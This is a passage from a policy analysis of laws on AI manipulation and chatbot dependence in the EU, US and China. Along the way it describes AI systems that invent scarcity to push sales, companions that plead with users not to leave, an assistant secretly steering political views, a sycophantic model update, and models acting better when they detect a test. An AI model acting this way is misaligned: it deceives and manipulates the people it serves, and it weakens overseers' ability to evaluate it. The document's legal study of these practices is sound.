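The EU's AI Act requires disclosure and bans the most harmful forms of manipulation by AI. Consumer law in the EU and the United States bans many milder forms when a business uses them on its customers. These laws differ mostly in how much harm an authority has to show, and none of them deals well with political influence.

### The ban in the AI Act

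An AI system breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets every part of the test. It must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

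The ban has applied since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No formal enforcement action was known by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The best guide to the test is therefore the European Commission's February 2025 *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Like the guidelines on disclosure, they do not bind the courts, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in its summary, *Prohibited practices*.

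Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness, so they matter little in a text chat. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines free choice, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Despite the word "purposefully", none of these techniques has to be intentional. The European Commission notes that a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because people rate its responses more highly when they are manipulative. In principle, the ban can therefore cover flattery that post-training produced by accident.

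Manipulation does not count as purposeful under the guidelines if it is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps against significant harm. A chatbot that makes things up by mistake may also fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. Under the guidelines, providers of general-purpose chatbots should take such precautions before release, through safe design, user controls and restrictions on use. In practice, the ban works partly as a duty to design chatbots safely, and a case could depend on a company's own test records.

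The distortion must be more than a minor influence. To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on their behaviour. Few chatbot users know much about those effects. The ban also protects people who notice an attempt to manipulate them but still can't resist it.

An authority only has to prove that a technique was likely to change someone's behaviour, not that it did. It usually judges this by the likely effect on an average member of the group that the system affects. Where that test works badly, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider a particular individual instead. This exception could matter a great deal for chatbots, because they routinely adapt to each user.

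Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, its duration, how easily it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A chatbot that tricked a million people out of €5 each would probably fall outside the ban because each person's loss would be small.

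### Three cases

The table shows how the test applies to a shopping assistant that falsely claims a product is scarce, a companion chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave, and an assistant that argues for one political side using true but selectively chosen facts.

| Part of the test | Shopping assistant | Companion | Political assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it hides its aim |
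| Aim or effect of distorting behaviour | Yes | Yes, though one plea may be too minor | Depends on how well it works |
| Impaired ability to decide | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Significant harm | Rarely | Only in serious cases | Hardly ever |
| Does the ban apply? | Usually not | Only in serious cases | Hardly ever |

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that only two coats remain at €90, when the warehouse holds 400, and she buys one immediately instead of comparing prices. The claim is deceptive even if no employee wrote it and the model learned that such claims increase sales. But the AI Act doesn't forbid it, because buying a €90 coat in a hurry isn't significant harm. The Act would forbid the same tactic if the chatbot used it to sell a worthless investment to someone who put her savings into it.

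The companion is harder to classify. The guidelines' example of psychological harm is a companion app whose human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. But they say the ban doesn't cover a companion whose human-like design makes it more engaging, as long as it doesn't also manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

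A single plea like those in the farewell experiment, which delayed people only briefly, clearly falls short of the harm required. Hundreds of pleas over a year might not, because under the guidelines cumulative effects count and psychological harm can build up slowly. An authority could act before the harm occurred, but it would have to show a plausible causal link between the pleading and the harm, which would be hard. The month-long trial of warm chatbots, for example, found no average effect on emotional health. The provider could also blame events in the user's own life, since the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. Evidence from one badly harmed user with a long transcript might therefore make a stronger case than an average across many users.

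For the third case, suppose a provider secretly instructs its assistant to argue against a basic income, as in the eight-week experiment, but using only true statements. The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, relevant and helpful to a person who wants to judge the argument. An assistant that argues one side because a student has asked for debating practice easily fits that description. The secretly instructed assistant doesn't, because it hides its aim, and using only true statements may not make its persuasion lawful. The EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer law that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

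The secret assistant would still have to distort people's behaviour substantially, and the hidden persuasion in that experiment barely moved opinion. Even a more effective assistant would almost never meet the harm requirement. Under the guidelines, harm to society can aggravate the listed kinds of harm, but a changed vote is not by itself a physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. To treat it as one, an authority would have to decide how the voter should have voted, which no democracy should want a regulator to do. A campaign that paid for such an assistant would face separate EU rules on political advertising, which require disclosure and explicit consent from anyone targeted using their personal data.

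Recent amendments to Article 5 show how much easier it is to ban an output than an effect on users such as dependence. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that in July 2026 the EU added two paragraphs of prohibitions concerning child sexual abuse material and sexual imagery of people who have not consented. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the prohibitions cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and whose provider has not taken adequate safety measures. Inspectors can test for these outputs with prompts, but they cannot test for dependence that way.

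### Consumer law in force

A business breaks the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive if it misleads or pressures consumers in a way likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying a product or keeping a subscription. The directive does not require the harm to be significant.

The shopping assistant clearly breaks this law. Its claim about the two coats is false, and availability is one of the things the directive says a trader must not mislead people about. If the assistant had tried to rush her into buying by falsely claiming that the offer would end that night, it would have used a practice that the directive lists as unfair in all circumstances. An authority would then not have to consider the effect on an average consumer.

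The companion's plea could count as an aggressive practice. The directive forbids "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so the plea does not have to lead to a payment. Whether a companion has power over a user who is attached to it is a fairly new legal question. But a company whose product has stored two years of a user's confidences, including what makes her feel guilty, has more leverage than most sellers. The case would be stronger if the companion pleaded when she tried to cancel her subscription.

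Consumer law mostly does not cover the political assistant. The directive applies only to practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and a voter is not buying anything.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would turn the directive's rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add new rules on digital practices. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, and it would apply a year after entering into force.

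Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic decisions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but that it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including companies that sell chatbots directly to consumers.

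The proposal would also blacklist certain deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten such designs two days before the proposal's publication. The Commission could add to the list without a new act of Parliament, so it could respond to a new deceptive design within months rather than years. It could also investigate the largest cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

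None of this helps a chatbot's users much unless a conversation counts as part of an interface. Article 10(1) does not mention conversation. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chatbot clearly has one. It is less clear whether a company "operates" its interface manipulatively when the app's layout is ordinary and only the replies are manipulative.

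The traditional idea of a dark pattern suggests that the law would treat only a narrow range of chatbot influence as manipulation. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dark pattern as an interface design that steers people into decisions they did not intend to make. On this account, the manipulation lies in the structure of the screen, not in whether the statements on it are true. A company could argue that its chatbot's sentences are statements, which other rules cover.

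The broader reading is better because chatbot users make choices through conversation, as they do elsewhere through buttons and menus. One of the examples in the Digital Services Act is repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. A companion that answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay does this in words. If courts accepted the broader reading, Article 10 would cover the companion without proof of significant harm. But the proposal would still apply only to commercial practices, so it would not cover the political assistant.

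Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, lists shopping agents among the things the proposed Digital Fairness Act regulates. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, write that it remains to be seen whether the proposal would protect consumers well on several subjects, including AI agents. Article 10 refers to deceiving or manipulating consumers, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers misleading a consumer's agent. If a shop's website misleads a customer's agent into choosing a more expensive hotel, the customer pays more but has never seen the interface. A sensible court would probably treat misleading the agent as misleading the customer, but this would be easier to argue if the law made it explicit.

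The proposal's general rules on advertising would apply to adverts in chats. Article 12 would stop traders from targeting adverts through profiling if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if they use sensitive data such as health information. For example, an assistant could not profile a user from what she had said about her depression to advertise a supplement to her. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 omits this broader ban, so it might allow an advert aimed at someone because she sounded lonely, though Article 10 or the ban on undue influence could still apply.

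This omission matters more for chatbots than for most websites because people tell chatbots so much. A company that earns money from adverts in chats also has a reason to keep users talking and trusting the chatbot's recommendations. Consumer law already requires traders to make commercial intent clear, so disguising a paid recommendation as the assistant's own opinion would be unlawful even without the new act.

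### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

American federal law covers similar conduct with much shorter rules. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the states have comparable laws. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their choices. The invented scarcity clearly meets this test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

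A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely misleads a reasonable user only if she might believe that a machine can be lonely. A prominent notice that the chatbot is an AI helps the company argue that she would not, although using a warm chatbot for a month made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious. The statement must also affect a choice she makes as a consumer, such as whether to renew.

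The other branch of the law, unfairness, requires no false statement. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test seems to suit the companion better, but there are two obstacles. First, the FTC wrote in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, so it would look for lost money or damage to health. Second, the company would argue that users could avoid the injury by closing the app. That argument is good when someone has used the app for 15 minutes, but much weaker when they have repeatedly tried to give it up. A later section covers how American authorities have used these powers against chatbot companies.

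American law offers even less protection against the political assistant than European law does. The assistant's arguments are not usually commercial, and political speech has the strongest constitutional protection. The FTC could perhaps act if the provider had advertised the assistant as neutral, because that would have misled customers about the product. Such a case would be useful because the agency would have to compare the secret instructions with the advertising but would not have to judge the politics.

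### Is the harm threshold too high?

The best-developed criticism of the AI Act's ban on manipulation is a joint report by the law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They argue that the design of companion apps violates Article 5, but that the article gives users little practical protection because its key terms are unclear and its requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. They want the Act to recognise damage from dependency and emotional manipulation even when there is no physical harm.

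This criticism is too pessimistic about the text of the guidelines, which list psychological harm separately and do not require a physical injury as well. It is more convincing about what would happen in a real case, because the European Commission says that psychological harm is harder to measure, and its main example of a harmful companion ends in suicidal behaviour or danger to others. A company could infer that dependency without such consequences does not count as significant harm. The Commission's example of a lawful companion suggests otherwise, because it assumes that the product is unlikely to cause unhealthy dependency. The Commission could remove this doubt by revising its guidelines to confirm that severe dependency can be significant harm in itself.

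The Future of Privacy Forum notes that lawmakers widened the ban in other respects before adopting it. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but it applied to physical or psychological harm of any size. The final text in effect traded a higher threshold for much broader coverage, adding manipulative and deceptive techniques and other kinds of harm but requiring the harm to be significant.

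Defenders of the significant-harm threshold usually argue that a lower one would catch ordinary persuasion. Honest argument would still be fairly safe, because an authority would have to show a manipulative or deceptive technique and an impaired decision. But the boundary is much less clear for emotional appeals. A charity may make people feel guilty about hungry children, and a car advert may play on a buyer's insecurity about his status. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It escapes the ban only because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. Without the threshold, such a chatbot could be illegal even though it helped its users.

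The guidelines say authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the AI Act's highest fines. It would be strange to expose a shop to a fine of 7% of its turnover for lying about two coats. Consumer law has dealt with such lies for two decades without outlawing advertising, partly because it concerns only commercial decisions. It makes sense to keep the AI Act's ban for serious harm and use consumer law for the rest, provided consumer law clearly covers what a chatbot says. If the final Digital Fairness Act does not cover conversations, the case for lowering the AI Act's threshold will be much stronger.

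### Manipulation as a systemic risk

Neither the AI Act's ban nor consumer law does much about an assistant that quietly favours one political side among millions of users. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing this. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" from the most capable ones. Harmful manipulation is one of four such risks that signatories must always consider, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

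The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. This is broader than Article 5 in ways that matter for the political assistant, because it includes beliefs and persuasion. It also does not require anyone to identify an injured voter. But the developer's duty is milder. It must study the risk and keep it acceptable, and is free to sell a model that can argue persuasively.

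Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most severe risks. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, in September 2025. The framework sets a warning level for a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies.

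In 2026 Google DeepMind published an evaluation of harmful manipulation in which 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The model used manipulative tactics when prompted to, and it was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by topic and country, so a good result on health questions in the UK is weak evidence of how a model would perform on financial advice in India.

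How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This is awkward for regulators because tactics are easier to count than their effects are to measure. A classifier can search a million transcripts for guilt trips and false urgency, but measuring their effect takes thousands of volunteers. If a developer reported only that its model gave fewer manipulative replies, that would not show the model had become less influential.

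Such tests have limits as legal evidence. They show what a model can do when someone tells it to manipulate, while Article 5 concerns what a product does or is likely to do. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, which the Commission's guidelines list as an example of a deceptive technique. A warning threshold set for severe, large-scale harm is far too high to detect a companion chatbot that begs its users to stay. To detect that, a developer would have to test the finished product, with its memory and character settings switched on, with people who have used it for months.

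## Can rules on design limit emotional dependence?

The EU's ban on manipulation applies to a companion chatbot only if an authority can show that serious harm is likely. China tells companies how to build and run companion chatbots, and inspectors can enforce several of its rules without proving that anyone was harmed. The best of these rules prohibits a chatbot from delaying a user who wants to leave. But no published study has measured whether the rules make people less dependent. Their most visible result so far is that large companies removed products that many adults valued.

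### What China's rules require

Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction", including care, companionship and support. They do not cover customer service, factual questions, work assistance, education or scientific research unless these involve such interaction.

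That condition makes it unclear whether the Measures cover general-purpose chatbots. They clearly don't cover an assistant that helps a student with an essay, but they may if she spends every evening discussing her breakup with it. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticise the term "emotional interaction" as too vague. They suggest looking at whether the exchanges continue over time, draw on the user's history, go beyond a task into comfort or companionship, and serve mainly to build a relationship. A general-purpose assistant could easily meet the first three criteria but not the last.

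Article 8 bans flattery that is excessive, induces dependence or addiction, and damages the user's real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Like the EU's bans, these are hard to enforce because an authority has to show what happened to the user. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to addict users, control their psychology or replace social contact. Few companies will write such a goal down, but an inspector could check whether they reward a model for longer sessions.

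Other duties are easier to check. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it must also show a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. The two-hour reminder applies to everyone in the full text of the rules, although a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), ties it to signs of dependence.

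Under Article 19, a chatbot must stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This would cover the pleas to stay in the farewell experiment. An inspector could test an app by saying goodbye to it 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without having to decide whether any user was dependent or had been hurt by an extra minute of chat.

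Under the crisis rules, if a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users can also copy and delete their chat histories, and a provider needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from their chats. The Measures have further rules for minors, including a ban on virtual partners, and for older users.

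Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or refusal to correct a breach, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. These amounts are negligible for a company as large as ByteDance, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments.

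### How the final rules differ from the draft

Early commentary often described a December 2025 draft that differs from the final rules in important ways. In February 2026 Singer and Sheehan, in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, expected that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. The table compares the final text with the unofficial English translation of the draft in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

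| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Flattery | No specific ban | Ban on excessive flattery that induces dependence and damages relationships |
| Detecting dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers must be able to warn about dependence and must act on signs they discover |
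| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A human operator takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider steps in and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

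Dropping the duty to assess every user's dependence was good for privacy, because a company can't assess dependence without analysing what users confide. But it also gave companies less reason to look for dependence. A provider must show a pop-up only when it discovers signs of dependence, so a company that never checks will rarely have to show one. Providers must still be able to warn about dependence, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

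The change to the rule on human takeover is harder to defend. Staffing a crisis team around the clock is expensive, but a user in danger at three in the morning may now get only automated replies until a relative answers the phone. Geopolitechs had warned that companies would find it almost impossible to obtain chats for training if they needed separate consent for all of them. The narrower rule leaves companies free to train on ordinary chats and learn from them which replies keep people talking.

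### What companies did

Several of the largest companies closed the relevant features. Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that ByteDance's Doubao told users on 3 July that its custom characters would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen announced the next day that it would disable its human-like and user-created characters on 10 July and related functions on 15 July.

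The Measures still allow AI companions for adults, although some headlines reported that China had banned them. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. The shutdowns also affected people who had no companion, because the closed features included characters for language learning and for writing scenes, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026).

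The Measures were probably not the only reason for the shutdowns. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, also mentioned a wish to spend less on features with limited commercial value. A company with a large general-purpose assistant has little reason to keep a minor feature if doing so risks an order to stop the service.

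Companies whose main business is companionship stayed open and asked users for more information. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article for the overseas edition of the People's Daily, Zhong (2026) found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood now require adults to give their name, national identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Yao Rong, an education scholar quoted in the article, warns that adding pop-ups and a mode for minors doesn't prove a platform has done its duty. Yao would also ask whether the product's design encourages dependence and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk.

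No published study has yet made the comparison that would show whether any of this helped. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance closed similar features a few weeks apart, so a study that surveyed their users throughout June and July could have compared people who had lost a companion with people who still had one. A study starting now could still follow former users, but those who moved to another companion were probably already more attached. Companies' safety assessments must cover how long people use a service, which will show whether use fell but not whether people went back to their friends.

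### Crisis protocols in American law

American state laws do much less about dependence in adults. Apart from notices, the main protection the twelve companion laws give users of all ages is a crisis protocol. Suppose a woman in New York talks to a companion for six hours every night and has stopped seeing her friends. The law entitles her only to reminders that she is talking to a machine, unless she mentions suicide or self-harm.

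In addition to detection and referral, California requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish its details. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because better detection, more distress among users or more false alarms could each raise it.

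California's law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Clinicians have such methods, including the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which they use to ask whether a person has wished to be dead, and then about thoughts of suicide, a method, intent, a plan and past attempts. Researchers validated the scale on people who answered those questions directly, so its validation doesn't show that a classifier can infer suicidal thoughts from a remark about sleeping badly. A company that calls its classifier evidence-based should be able to show how often it agrees with a clinical assessment of the same users, including those who mention their distress only in passing.

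The response also needs evidence that it helps. A banner with a helpline number is a reasonable minimum, but counting banners doesn't show whether anyone called or was safer afterwards. China's approach is more forceful because it alerts someone who knows the user. This could save a person who would never have rung a helpline. It could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot at all, and it could be dangerous if the emergency contact is an abusive husband.

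Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, traces this difference to how the two countries view users. Xin says American law lets people decide for themselves what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their real social relationships. The contrast is fair for adults, though American states are much more protective of minors.

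### Limits that companies set themselves

Some companies have set limits on flattery and reliance that no law required, partly in response to a mistake by OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

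OpenAI's update had done well in the usual tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. An output filter would have caught hardly any of the flattering replies, whereas a mandatory sycophancy test might well have stopped the update. China's list of what a safety assessment must cover includes training data, crisis handling and time spent, but it doesn't mention flattery, even though the Measures ban it.

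In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on emotional reliance to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The section tells them to avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's similar document, its constitution for Claude, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It says Claude may give someone emotional support, but should also care whether that person has other good sources of it.

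OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update raised the share of replies meeting its own standard from 50% to 97% in a set of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance. Its own automated system graded the replies. But better replies don't necessarily make users less dependent. A chatbot could advise a man every night to call his sister, and he might still talk only to the chatbot. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a trial showing that these rules, or OpenAI's break prompts, reduce dependence.

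### How could a provider tell who is dependent?

China's pop-up duty and many voluntary measures rely on companies being able to recognise dependent users. Companies have three main sources of evidence for this, each with its own errors.

| Evidence | Likely false alarm | Likely miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | A novelist who writes with a character for five hours | A man who chats for 20 minutes a night and has stopped seeing anyone else | Low, since nobody reads the chats |
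| Questionnaires | Someone who scores high while grieving but has plenty of support | Someone who gives the answers that avoid restrictions | Moderate, since users choose what to reveal |
| Signals in conversations | Someone who jokes that the chatbot is their only friend | Someone who never mentions their isolation | High, since a system analyses everything they confide |

Time spent with a chatbot is the easiest thing to measure, and heavier users in the trial by MIT and OpenAI were more dependent on average by the end. But an average is a poor basis for judging one person. Those heavier users also all averaged less than half an hour a day, so a limit low enough to affect them would interrupt people using a companion to practise Spanish.

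Dong and Wang propose that providers assess users for dependence before letting them open an intense feature such as a customised romantic partner. Providers would use questionnaires with direct questions, together with signs in users' behaviour. The proposal follows the checks that financial firms make before selling risky investments. Providers would repeat the assessment when a user's behaviour changed, and users could appeal to a human reviewer.

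A test before first use can find people who may be vulnerable, but it can't detect a dependence that hasn't developed yet. Repeated ratings can show a change, though the number of people flagged depends heavily on the threshold. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users who showed the "dependency" pattern wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that warned everyone with this pattern might warn nearly a quarter of its users.

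Conversations contain the most informative evidence, such as a user asking whether to shower or eat first, or mentioning that nobody else listens. They also show why accuracy matters so much when a condition is rare. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Take that as the rate of dependence, and suppose that a classifier catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag:

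- 1,350 of the 1,500 who are dependent
- 9,985 of the 998,500 who are not

Only about 12% of the flagged users would be dependent. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, more than four in ten flagged users would not be dependent. A companion app probably has a higher share of dependent users, which would improve these figures, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that share.

A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. A wrongly flagged user can ignore a pop-up. Calling her mother or suspending her account would do much more harm, so it needs much better evidence. The final Measures roughly follow this principle, since signs of dependence lead only to a notice, while a call to an emergency contact requires clear danger or a major loss.

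Dong and Wang's proposal is less careful. They want companies to use assessments mainly to adjust the service, not to exclude people. But they would suspend intense features for high-risk users who lack a guardian or other support, and require a contact person's consent before offering emotional companionship to someone with a mental health problem. An adult with depression would need another person's permission to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and people with nobody to ask would be the most likely to lose access.

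Some design rules help dependent users without identifying them first. For example, a rule could bar chatbots from pressuring any user to stay in a conversation, or bar developers from rewarding longer sessions in training.

### Paternalism and the loss of comfort

The shutdowns hurt some of the people the Measures were meant to protect. In *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, Fu (2026) interviewed Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Other users described an "emotional void" to Sixth Tone in *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

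Li's comparison with parents expresses the objection well. She is an adult, she knew what she was talking to, and nobody had shown that it was harming her. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that some users also suspect the government's real aim is to raise the birth rate. The Measures don't mention births, but they forbid content that violates "socialist core values" as well as content that encourages suicide. Users in China therefore have good reason to worry when a companion app that must police political content also asks for their identity number.

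A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* argues that banning companions could make loneliness worse. The month-long trials don't support this as a general prediction, because warm chatbots had no clear effect on participants' loneliness. But those averages could easily hide a few people who have nobody else and would lose most from a ban.

The Measures still allow adult companions, so closing these features was the companies' choice. But the regulators are partly responsible, because cautious companies are likely to remove more than a law requires when its definition is vague and regulators can shut down their service. A narrower definition would have given them less reason to do so.

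Grief doesn't show whether a relationship was good for someone. People also grieve for partners who treated them badly, and Li could have felt the same distress whether she had been happier with the companion or more isolated because of it. That uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about taking companions away, but it doesn't justify designing them to be hard to leave.

Much of the conflict disappears if rules restrict what companies do to users and leave adults free to choose a companion. The exit rule, for example, helps people do what they have just said they want to do. Limits that users set for themselves would also fit this approach. Many people on the chatbot addiction forum studied by Zhu and colleagues had tried to cut down and relapsed, and an optional daily limit that took a day to remove might help them. The Measures require a usage-limit setting only in the mode for minors.

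Regulators could also make the closure of a service less painful for users. The Measures require advance notice but don't specify how much. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and let users export their conversations until 15 October. Alibaba's Qwen gave six days' notice for its human-like characters and closed them five days before the new right to copy chat histories took effect. A three-month minimum notice period, with time to export chat histories, would have cost Alibaba little and given Qwen's users a chance to say goodbye.

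## How are children affected, and do the rules for them fit?

The case for letting people choose a companion freely is much weaker for children than for adults, and lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have written stricter rules for children. Surveys show that many children use chatbots and that some confide in them. But the month-long trials of warm chatbots and the farewell experiment included only adults, so the rules for children rest largely on inference.

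### What surveys of young people show

In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children that age for interface, a think tank. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates came to 26%. If the survey covered each age equally, about 280 of the children were 11 or 12, so the margin of error is roughly six points. The gap is too wide to be chance, though some children may have exaggerated.

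Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. That is probably between 15 and 40 children, so the percentage is only a rough estimate. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions and 23% regularly used AI built into social media, such as Snapchat's My AI, although most of these services restrict access for children under 13.

Across all ages, 92% of the young people who used generative AI said they spent more time than they would like on at least one kind of it. The figure was 59% for users of companions, 57% for AI in social media and 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, because the answers are young people's feelings about their use, not a diagnosis. The differences between products could reflect who chooses companions as well as how companies design them. Half of regular companion users reported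 negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to want a companion.

Estimates of companion use also depend heavily on the definition. In a statement from the New York State Senate, James Steyer of the campaign group Common Sense Media says three in four teenagers use companions, far above the 16% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who used them regularly. Age may explain part of this gap, but so may the meaning of "use", which could cover both a teenager who tried a character app once and one who talks to it every night.

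### What lawmakers infer from children's development

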